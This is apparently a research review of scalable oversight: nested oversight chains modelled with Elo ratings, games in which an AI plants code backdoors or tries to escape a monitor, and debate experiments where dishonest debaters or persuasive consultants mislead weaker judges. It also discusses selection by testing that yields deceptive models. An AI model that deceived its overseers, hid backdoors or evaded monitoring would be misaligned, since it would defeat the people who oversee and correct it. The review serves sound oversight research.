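Two steps work slightly better than any other number, but the chain still fails more than 80% of the time. Dividing the gap into more steps doesn't help. However small the steps are, the overseer's lead can't exceed 200 points, so no step can be more than 76% likely to succeed. With ten steps, the whole chain succeeds only 3% of the time.

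### The best number of steps

The 200-point head start makes a second step worthwhile here. Without it, and with equal slopes, one step is always best. For example, with a general gap of 400 points and no head start, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time and the whole chain 6%. With four steps of 100 points, the chain succeeds 2% of the time.

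Suppose the odds against the overseer are y to 1 in each of n equal steps. The chain succeeds with probability 1/(1 + y)^n. Elo advantages add, so the odds multiply, and the odds against crossing the whole gap in one step are y^n to 1. That single step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + y^n). Expanding (1 + y)^n gives 1, y^n and other positive terms, so it is always larger than 1 + y^n, and the chain is always less likely to succeed than the single step.

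If the game favours the overseen system, a chain does even worse, because each new overseer has to overcome the same disadvantage. Engels and colleagues reach the same conclusion using calculus. For unequal slopes, they rely on numerical results, in which one step is always best once the domain gap exceeds roughly the general gap times the average of the two slopes.

At the other extreme, where the game heavily favours the overseer, they find that the best number of steps approaches:

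best n = general gap × ln(10) / 400

This is about one step for every 174 points. For a general gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps and the numerical search gives nine. With that gap and a head start of 1,200 points, oversight succeeds 15% of the time with one step, 87% with two and 98% with nine.

They also find that a wider general gap makes oversight easier if the domain gap stays the same. In the 500/300 example, raising the general gap to 700 lifts the best chain's chance of success from 18% to 38%, and that chain now has four steps. This doesn't mean that a smarter opponent is easier to oversee, because the target plays the game exactly as well as before. It now needs 200 more points of general capability to do so, which means the intermediate systems are weaker at the game than overseers of the same general rating by a larger margin. This gives the chain more room to climb.

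When the slopes differ, the steps are no longer equally hard. Another of their examples has a slope of 1 for the overseers and 2 for the systems they oversee, with both gaps at 2,000. In a chain of five steps, the overseers' chances are 99.9%, 99%, 91%, 50% and 9%. The whole chain succeeds about 4% of the time, compared with one in 100,000 for a single step. Nearly all the risk is in the last two steps, so someone who tested only the first three would see them all succeed about 90% of the time.

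A chain also needs both slopes to be above zero. If the overseen systems' slope is zero, a slightly stronger system is as hard for the first overseer to oversee as the target itself. The first step is then no easier than overseeing the target directly, and every later step can only lower the overall chance of success. If the overseers' slope is zero, the last overseer is no better at the game than the first, so the last step is no easier than overseeing the target directly.

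In debate, the fitted debater line was roughly flat. If that line is right, intermediate judges add nothing, and success depends on how good the first judge is. A reader of Engels and colleagues' April 2025 summary asked whether debate is then limited by the judging model's alignment and resistance to deception. These results imply that it is, and that adding stronger judges further up the chain would not remove the limit.

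### Success rates at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues then applied the formula to the lines they had fitted for their four games. Apart from debate, the games work like this:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out which player is secretly the Mafia member (the Houdini), who eliminates one of them each night.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it passes the usual tests but gives a wrong answer on one particular input. The Guard reads the program and decides whether somebody has tampered with it.
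- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the system that monitors it. A third model narrates events and decides whether the AI got out.

For a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps in each game, Engels and colleagues estimate these chances of success:

| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
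| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate appears about four times as safe as anything else mostly because guessing alone would give 50%. Since the debater line is nearly flat, the best chain has a single step, and debate's 51.7% amounts to the accuracy of one verdict. A judge with that accuracy would get only 17 more questions right per thousand than a coin toss would, so it could barely tell true answers from false ones.

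The other games have no such 50% floor. In Backdoor Code, the Guard wins automatically if the Houdini fails to produce a working backdoor in five attempts. Engels and colleagues found that stronger models won more often because they produced more working backdoors, not because their backdoors were harder to spot. Some of the Guard's success therefore comes from coding failures that a much better programmer would avoid. In Wargames, the result depends on how readily the narrator lets an escape plan work. Engels and colleagues told the narrator to be strict and limited each side to five actions a turn, and say that this made little difference. A 10% success rate in one of these games and a 52% rate in debate don't measure the same thing, so ranking them would be a mistake.

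Guessing also affects how many steps are best. Suppose the 500/300 example were a debate, and each judge's success rate ran from 50% to 100% instead of starting at zero. One step would succeed 58% of the time, two steps 51% and three steps 46%. One step would now be best, but largely because it would require only one lucky guess. Judges who only guessed would succeed 50% of the time over one step, 25% over two and 12.5% over three.

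All four figures are extrapolations. The tested models spanned only 274 points, so no overseer faced a system 400 points stronger. Intermediate overseers make each gap smaller, but the whole chain still has to cover 400 points, at least 126 of which lie outside the range where the slopes were measured. Engels and colleagues assume that the lines continue without reaching a plateau. In their April 2025 summary, they also report that success in their games falls to nearly zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, which requires an even longer extrapolation.

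None of these rates is near what regulators require of other dangerous technologies, the comparison that motivated the work. American nuclear reactors must have a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year. An overseer would need a 1,600-point lead to fail only once in 10,000 games. Chains make the requirement harder to meet. For a ten-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed 99.9% of the time, which requires a 1,200-point lead at every step.

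Engels and colleagues hope that estimates from more realistic games will one day give the probability that people lose control of a powerful AI. They propose calling this number the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who estimated the risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a newspaper article about the proposal, reported that Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, had put the chance of a highly advanced AI threatening humanity's existence at 90%. The failure rates of around 90% in three of the games don't support that figure, because they describe prompted models playing simplified games, at a capability gap that nobody has tested.

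### Independence and trust

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent. If a chain has two independent steps that each succeed 60% of the time, the chain succeeds 36% of the time. If the second overseer succeeds in exactly the cases where the first did, the figure is 60%, and if their failures overlap as little as possible, it is 20%. Overseers built by the same company from similar data probably share blind spots, in which case the product would understate the chain's chance of success. On the other hand, a model that came through the first step with a subtle flaw might be unusually bad at noticing the same flaw in its successor. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could make errors compound or shrink, but they simulated only single steps, so their data can't show which.

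It is harder to defend the assumption that a system becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won one game. In debate, winning means that the judge picked the right answer to one question. The verdict does not change the debaters, one of which was instructed to argue for the false answer, so it does not make either of them an honest judge for the next round.

Connecting the two would require training the debaters on the verdicts, and training uses thousands of verdicts rather than the result of a single game. The product formula underestimates success in that a few wrong verdicts needn't ruin the resulting model, but it overestimates success if thousands of correct ones only teach the model to behave well when a judge is checking. The formula also counts any chain with a failed step as a failure, but the people running the chain may not notice the failed step. They would see a model that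 had passed its test and would promote it to overseer.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models alignment testing as natural selection, in which models that score well pass on traits to the next generation. Most of the simulated testing strategies ended with deceptive models that scored highly but had poor values. Significant improvements in scores, deception and values together came only in the scenario where evaluators kept improving and tests kept changing. A chain of overseers supplies better evaluators as it goes, but repeating the same debate at every level would not change the tests. Because the simulation relies on simplifying assumptions, it can show how selection by testing goes wrong but can't estimate how often that would happen.

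### Chains that train models

Engels and colleagues suggest that future experiments could train a series of models, each on the beliefs or behaviour of the one below it. Researchers have run chains like this since 2023, mostly to study weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers and sometimes outperforms that weaker model.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports the best-known early result. On chess puzzles, training a strong model directly on a much weaker model's answers brought diminishing benefits as the gap between them widened. With two models of intermediate size between them, accuracy kept rising. The paper still concludes that simple chains will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

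In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), putting an intermediate model between a weak supervisor and Mistral-7B consistently lowered a measure of deception. The suggested reason is that the intermediate model knows some things the weak one doesn't, so Mistral-7B has fewer areas where it can misbehave unnoticed. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini. The middle step gave some protection, but the weak model's errors still damaged the strong model too much.

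Two larger experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether chains help at all. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, returned to chess puzzles with a series of Qwen models ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The smallest solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. They trained a small additional network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether each answer was correct, and the student learned only from the answers this network rated most likely to be correct. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, used mathematics problems and an older series of Qwen models. Their teacher scored the student's own attempts word by word instead of providing answers to copy. They first trained the smallest model intensively on the problems, and each student then became the teacher of the next.

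The table compares the largest student's accuracy when it learned directly from the smallest teacher and when it learned through a chain:

| Experiment | Direct | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess, unfiltered answers | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess, trusted answers only | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| Bao and colleagues, mathematics, standard method | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Bao and colleagues, mathematics, alternative method | 79.9% | 79.4% |

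With filtering, the chess chain also beat a student trained directly by the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 46.1%, and one trained on the same number of correct answers, which scored 40.0%. In mathematics, all eight chains finished below direct training, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. These differences are about a point and each comes from a single run, so the agreement across chains is better evidence than any one comparison.

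The subjects and training methods both differ, so it isn't clear which of them explains the disagreement. The filter can't be the whole explanation, because the unfiltered chess chain also gained a little. The filter does seem to have made the chess chain's gain large enough to be worthwhile, but it needs correct answers to learn from. In the chess experiment, these came from other puzzles of the same kind. In other subjects, Uzunoğlu and colleagues successfully trained the filter on one set of questions and used it on another, but it worked less well when the form of the task changed. Overseers of a superhuman system would have correct answers only for easier problems, and would have to hope that the filter still worked on the hard ones.

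The mathematics experiment also suggests that a more capable overseer is not always a better one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the middle of the chain solved 53.0% of the problems, compared with 39.8% for the smallest model, yet the next student learned slightly more from the smallest. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may pass on only part of what the original expert learned. The nested oversight formula cannot account for this, because it assumes that each new overseer's skill depends only on its general rating, not on how it was trained.

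These experiments also show that a student can outperform its teacher, so multiplying the success rates of each step doesn't predict how well a training chain will do. A teacher that fails on 93% of chess puzzles can still produce a student that solves nearly half of them, because the teacher's better answers bring out abilities the student already has. But apart from the deception measure in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, the experiments measure only ability, and none includes a student that is trying to fool its teacher. Bao and colleagues warn that chains may amplify a teacher's biases and unsafe habits even while accuracy improves, so a chain that scores well could still produce an untrustworthy overseer.

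## Making the debaters stronger while the judge stays the same

If a wider capability gap makes oversight harder, a judge should be right less often as the debaters improve. Experimenters can test this by keeping one judge and giving it stronger and stronger debaters. They have three ways of making debaters stronger:

- They can switch to a more capable model, as Engels and colleagues did when they found roughly flat debater ratings.
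- They can use best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N versions of an argument and the experimenter keeps the most persuasive one, usually according to another model.
- They can train the model by rewarding it for arguments that win over the judge.

Best-of-N is a substitute for training that takes less compute. Both favour whatever convinces the judge, but best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and usually applies much less optimisation pressure.

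### Two early experiments with hidden stories

Anthropic published one of the first such experiments in 2023, in a progress update by Ansh Radhakrishnan. The questions were about passages that the judge couldn't see. Every debater was a version of Claude 2, which Radhakrishnan strengthened with reinforcement learning, best-of-N selection or both. Each debater wrote one opening statement without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had struggled to respond to each other.

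Both methods made the debaters more persuasive, and combining them had a larger effect. But the judge's accuracy showed no strong trend as the debaters improved. Radhakrishnan had hoped it would rise, and suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough.

Accuracy did rise in the same project, from 73.1% to 77.7%, but this was because Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on questions with known answers. The figures compare earlier and later versions of the judge across all the debaters. A judge that had the same training but never saw any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned something about reading debates.

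The update also covers debaters with different Elo ratings, a case that debates between identical copies leave out. The judge's accuracy in these debates depended heavily on whether the stronger debater was defending the truth. Training the judge reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

A few months later, Khan and colleagues did find that stronger debaters helped. They built 20 debaters from four language models, using best-of-N and a method in which a model criticises a draft argument and the debater rewrites it. GPT-4-Turbo, which like the judge could not see the story, chose the most persuasive versions.

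Each debater earned a rating by competing against the others in a tournament, then debated a copy of itself on new questions. The higher the debaters' rating, the more often the judge was right. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. The trend also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as judges, even though GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments, so it wasn't specific to one judge.

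With the strongest debaters, the scores were:

| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

For the human trials, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. Some only read finished debates, while others could question the debaters after each round, and the two groups did equally well. The judges also underestimated their own accuracy. Excluding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on those 94% of the time.

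This result was more encouraging for AI debaters than the one Michael and colleagues obtained in 2023, when debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. However, the human judges' scores come only from debates between GPT-4-Turbo debaters with best-of-16 selection, so they show that debate helps people who haven't read the story, but not that people do better as the debaters get stronger. The evidence for that trend comes from the model judges.

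Better quoting probably explains part of the trend. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations, and longer ones, while weaker debaters were more likely to make quotations up. Accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, but rose above its level in a normal debate when they left only the quotations. Human judges' mistakes also fit this explanation, since the most common cause was that the honest debater had quoted the wrong passages. A stronger debater gives the judge more of the evidence it lacks, but this advantage should run out once debaters are quoting the best passages.

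Debaters can also become more persuasive for reasons unrelated to the truth. GPT-4-Turbo tended to pick longer arguments, so Khan and colleagues had to limit debaters to 150 words a turn.

### More persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend in consultancy, where the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This happened because selection improved the arguments for wrong answers more than those for right ones. They suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending the truth, leaving more room to improve at defending falsehoods.

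In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael objects that the judge was far too easy to exploit, because it agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that always agreed with the consultant would score exactly 50%. If the judge agreed with truthful consultants 94% of the time and lying ones 86%, it would be right 54% of the time, which is the score in the table. A better consultant could do little to improve such a judge's accuracy.

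Michael's group, the NYU Alignment Research Group, tried again in 2024 with a better-calibrated judge. It first reported that accuracy rose with debater skill, but that the same happened in baselines without debate's distinctive features. The finished paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), found the improvement in debate but no such relationship in consultancy. This supports the claim that more persuasive consultants don't help a judge but needn't harm one that is suitably sceptical, which is weaker than Khan and colleagues' claim.

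### Nine tasks and a smaller gain

Both of the early experiments used QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether the results would hold elsewhere, and in 2024 they ran debates on nine tasks with 128 questions each:

- In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. These were QuALITY, BoolQ and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with an article explaining each answer.
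- In five tasks, nothing was hidden. These were TruthfulQA, PrOntoQA, ordinary GPQA, the college-level test MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems.
- The ninth task, MMMU, had college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

In the main experiment, Gemini Pro 1.5 debated itself in front of four judges. The table compares debate with direct answering on the text tasks:

| Judge | Debate with a hidden article | Debate with nothing hidden |
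|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, and debate made no significant difference to its score on image questions. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but on tasks with an article, giving the judge the article worked best.

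Kenton and colleagues then varied the debaters, rating the four models and a fifth debater, Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 selection, in debates with one argument per side. On tasks with a hidden article, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. On tasks with nothing hidden, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill as it had in Khan and colleagues' study.

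The small effect is less discouraging than it seems, because the main judge in this part, Gemini Pro 1.5, was at least as capable as every debater. Replacing Gemma 7B with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater therefore only brought the debater up to the judge's level, and such a judge has little to gain from better arguments. Gemini Pro 1.0 is a more informative judge because it was weaker than Gemini Pro 1.5, but the results with it were broadly similar.

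Selecting the best of four arguments (best-of-4) seemed to make Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive but didn't noticeably change the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues saw this as a mildly bad sign for training. Two years later, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported that debate's main benefit emerges during training, so best-of-4 selection was probably too weak a test.

### Why the early results disagree

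| Experiment | How the debaters became stronger | What chose the best argument | Effect on the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training and best-of-N | A judge model | No clear trend |
| Khan and colleagues | Different models, best-of-N and rewriting | GPT-4-Turbo, without the story | Rose |
| Kenton and colleagues | Different models and best-of-4 | The debater model | Rose a little, mainly with a hidden article |

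The selection method may explain why best-of-4 did so little for Kenton and colleagues. They chose among only four arguments, and had the debater model choose instead of a model standing in for the judge. The selection method can't explain why Anthropic disagreed with Khan and colleagues, because both used nearly the same one, scoring each candidate argument with a placeholder in place of the opponent's reply.

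The range of debaters is a better explanation. Khan and colleagues found that the choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness more than anything done to the model afterwards, and Anthropic used only Claude 2. Anthropic's questions were also easier to guess. Its judge scored 67% without seeing any arguments, compared with 48% for Khan and colleagues' judge, so Anthropic's judge relied less on the debate.

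Anthropic's debaters also could not reply to each other, but this probably mattered less. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

The information gap best explains why Khan and colleagues found a larger effect than Kenton and colleagues. In Kenton and colleagues' results, the trend was clearest when the judge couldn't see the article. Stronger debaters reliably help a judge who needs them to find information, but there is much less evidence that they help a judge who has the same information and can't reason as well.

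### Whether honesty pays

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the debaters which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues also tested a model defending the answer it believed. Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the right answer on 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of image questions. As a consultant, it convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong. When it debated an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting its wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones.

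Because stronger consultants pick the right answer more often, final accuracy can rise even with a judge who believes everything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues avoid this by comparing the judge's belief in an honest model with its belief in a lying one, a measure they call the agent score difference:

agent score difference = ln(probability for the true answer) − ln(probability for the false answer)

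The model defends each answer in a separate run, so the two probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. These invented numbers show why that matters:

| Invented case | Judge's belief in the model when it is honest | Judge's belief in the model when it lies | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak consultant | 70% | 50% | 0.34 |
| Strong consultant | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Weak debater against its copy | 65% | 35% | 0.62 |
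| Strong debater against its copy | 80% | 20% | 1.39 |

The strong consultant is more convincing than the weak one on both sides, so it has almost nothing to gain from honesty. The debaters' figures, unlike the consultant's, add up to 100% if both copies speak at the same time, because the judge reads the same debate whichever copy we call the honest one. The measure is then equivalent to a score for the judge's accuracy. This equivalence doesn't hold in consultancy, which is why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that earlier experiments compared debate and consultancy unfairly.

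They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five versions of stronger models. Models gained the most from honesty in debate. In consultancy, models gained less from honesty than if the judge had ignored them and answered alone. More capable models gained more from honesty in debate and when the judge read a single argument without asking questions, but not in consultancy. They suspect that talking to the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate.

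The trend in debate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent score difference and the measure of capability can rise together by definition. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured a model's capability by its expected score, weighted by how likely it is to argue for each answer. Suppose a model debates a copy of itself and always prefers the side that scores higher. If the judge's confidence in the correct answer rises from 70% to 90%, the agent score difference rises from 0.85 to 2.20, and the model's expected score rises from −0.36 to −0.11. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by rating debaters in a separate tournament on different questions.

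### Four cells out of 36

A 2026 experiment used images instead of language. It was a more thorough version of the demonstration in which Irving and colleagues' programs revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only four of them. They used three collections of images (digits, clothes and everyday objects), each in an original and a harder version.

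In consultancy, one player names what is in the image and picks the four cells that best support its claim. In debate, the same player takes turns with an opponent who picks cells to make the judge doubt the claim. Both players are programs that search through the possible choices, not language models, so at full strength each plays perfectly against that judge. To weaken a player, the experimenters had it choose at random from its best few options, or from its best few thousand. They mainly measured selection accuracy, which is how often the first player names the right thing.

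The judge had been trained on random cells, and at first the experimenters left it unchanged. As optimisation increased, the consultant's selection accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points across the six sets of images. The consultant had got better at finding the rare groups of cells that fooled the judge, without learning anything new about the images. In debate, selection accuracy stayed roughly flat, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above where it started.

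A much simpler method did almost as well as debate. It averages the judge's opinion over all 58,905 possible groups of four cells, with no skilful selection, which is equivalent to the starting point for both protocols. When both debaters were equally strong, debate never beat this average by more than 2.9 points. The opponent mostly kept the first player away from misleading cells and added little else.

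On five of the six sets, the judge's own guesses at first became more accurate as the consultant got stronger, because the consultant chose clearer cells. They became less accurate only near the consultant's full strength, when it began to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers who tested only up to moderate strength would have concluded that stronger consultants help the judge.

When the experimenters trained new judges on the cells that the players actually chose, debate's advantage disappeared. On the original digits, when the judge was also given the first player's claim, selection accuracy was 94.4% in consultancy, 93.4% to 94.1% in debates with two turns and 88.3% to 88.9% in debates with four. The judge had learned to accept the claim most of the time but penalise it when the cells contradicted it, which kept the consultant mostly honest. Strong consultants had therefore done harm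 because the earlier judges hadn't learned to account for someone choosing the evidence.

Averaging works unusually well on images because four random cells often give a good idea of the digit. A tenant could rarely tell from four random sentences of her lease whether she can leave early. The players also couldn't explain anything, so a judge with limited reasoning couldn't use theirs.

### Stronger critics

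Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) used language models to study which side of a debate needs to be strong. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic then argues that the solution is wrong, and in some versions the proposer replies. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and weaker judges evaluated the debates, which covered 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles.

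For each problem, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. They used the judge's scores for all of these to work out how often the selected solution would be correct under weak or strong selection on either side. A judge can be useful for training even if many of its verdicts are wrong, as long as it gives better solutions higher scores on average.

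Without a critic, selecting solutions that the judge liked improved accuracy on the visual puzzles by about 20 points. In programming, the solutions got worse while the judge became more convinced by them. Adding a critic solved this problem, but selecting the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks. Adding a reply helped in programming and visual puzzles but hurt in formal proof.

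Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by including a worked counterexample. In one problem, the proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a small network. The weaker critique calculated the answer for a centre point with two neighbours and got 6, the same as the formula, but still claimed the formula was wrong. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The stronger critique calculated 4 for the same network, and the judge rejected the solution completely.

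The judge was right to reject it, but the stronger critique was also wrong. The correct average is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first neighbour, one step back and three more, on average, to reach the second. Selection had produced a more convincing critique with faulty arithmetic that a weak judge couldn't detect. The same kind of error could just as easily lead the judge to reject a correct solution.

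Gould and colleagues warn that their method is too noisy to detect small benefits from better critics. Their critics also could not think privately, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique added little except in programming debates with replies. As with the images, much of the benefit came from asking a weak judge many times rather than from making the critics stronger.

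### Which debaters get stronger

Making a consultant stronger is risky for a fixed judge, especially one that trusts too easily or hasn't learned how consultants choose their evidence. Making both debaters stronger also widens the capability gap, but it has not clearly made the judge less accurate in any of these experiments. It helps when the debaters can see a text that the judge needs but can't see, and makes little difference when there is no such information gap. In the rating model, the debater slope is below zero in the first case and near zero in the second.

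This conclusion is much safer for debaters near the judge's level than for debaters far above it, and it depends on the two sides being evenly matched. Anthropic's uneven debates show how much accuracy a judge can lose when only the liar is stronger. For a developer with a fixed judge, the gap between the two debaters may therefore matter more than their gap with the judge.

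## Changing the judge: a minimum level or a smaller gap

Experimenters can replace the judge instead of strengthening the debaters. A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 tested two judges on 106 questions about three fictional continents. The debaters were two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. One judge was another copy of the same model, and the other was an older Llama with 8 billion parameters. The debaters had a page-long description of the continent, which the judge couldn't see. One question asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economy relative to its rival's.

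In some runs, the judge could also check a few claims with a further copy of the 70B model, which had the description and could answer only "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Fact-checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

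Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the perfect score with 20 checks, which comes from 39. A judge who is wrong 1.9% of the time would get a perfect score in about half of all samples of 39 debates.

Without fact-checks, the small judge was wrong about ten times as often as the large one. Allowing a few fact-checks narrowed the information gap but made both judges less accurate. When the large judge changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, it was usually because the fact-checker had wrongly contradicted the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a state had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the fact-checker answered "no". The small judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then took the confirmation as support for the whole argument.

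The large judge is more capable than the small one, but it is also the same model as the debaters, so it has no capability gap with them. The experimenter suggested that either difference could explain its success, but ran out of money before testing them. In the rating model, whether the gap matters depends on the debater slope, which an experiment can't measure by changing only the judge.

Testing two 8B debaters with the 8B judge would have been more informative. If the dishonest side then won only about 2% of debates, the gap would explain the small judge's mistakes. If it still won about 19%, the judge's level would be the better explanation. It would also help to know how often each judge picks the right answer without a debate, since the large model may just be better at spotting the more likely answer.

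### Five pairings with different gaps

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings, varying both the judge and the debaters. In their debates, the critic agrees or disagrees with the proposer's solution, and the two then speak for two more rounds before the judge rules on the solution. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is a harder baseline for debate to beat than consultancy with an assigned answer.

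The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. Each puzzle shows example grids, and the solver must work out the rule that transforms them and apply it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores. The F1 score for right solutions is:

F1 = 2 × right solutions accepted / (2 × right solutions accepted + wrong solutions accepted + right solutions rejected)

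The F1 score for wrong solutions works the same way, with the roles of accepting and rejecting reversed. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts them all. The judge's accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, because its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones.

In the table, the solve rates are for each model working alone, and the lift is the gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in hundredths:

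| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debaters' solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Difference | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 |
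| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | 15.7 |

The three large lifts are statistically significant. The other two are not, though the experiment could have missed a lift of up to about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 points for the smaller Qwen pairing. Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model that bad reasoning is acceptable.

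### Why simple explanations fail

The logic pairings had by far the widest gaps and some of the largest lifts, so a narrow gap isn't what makes debate work. A wide gap doesn't explain the lifts either. The larger Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing had almost the same gap on the same programming tasks, but debate helped only the Qwen judge.

The judge's own skill at the task doesn't predict the lift much better. Gemini 3 Flash solved one in eight logic puzzles and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not. Within programming, the results fit a minimum skill level between 59% and 65%, but three pairings are very little evidence.

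Comparing programming with logic is also risky, because a puzzle that is hard to solve may be easy to check. When a critic says a grid breaks a rule, the judge can check this against the examples. Following a critic's account of what a program does takes more work. Critics wrongly objected to right solutions in at most 1.7% of the puzzles but in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates. Elasky and colleagues think this is because it is easier to make a false claim about a program sound plausible. A 12.5% solve rate may therefore understate how well a judge can follow a debate about puzzles.

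All the debater models were better at checking solutions than at finding them. This is another possible explanation, since it would give every critic something useful to add, but it was also true of the debaters in the two pairings where debate made no difference.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions that fit the results better: the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims.

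In the table below, the critic's advantage is its own macro-F1 minus that of a judge who sees only the solution, worked out from the published scores and counts of verdicts. The checking rates are the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some work of its own, such as tracing a program on a new input:

| Debaters and judge | Critic's advantage | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
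|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 19 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 18 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 1 | 67% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | −6 | 82% | 31% |

The gpt-oss row shows that a general capability gap can be misleading. The 120B model solved more problems than the 20B model but was slightly worse at recognising wrong solutions, so it could give its judge little help.

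One programming task shows how criticism can help a judge. The program had to build a tree with n points whose branch sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge could confirm this without being able to solve the problem. It worked out the minimum again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and saw that the program should have refused, since the minimum there is 5.

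In another task, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic cited this input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table in which the program handled 0 as a special case. The program had no such special case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

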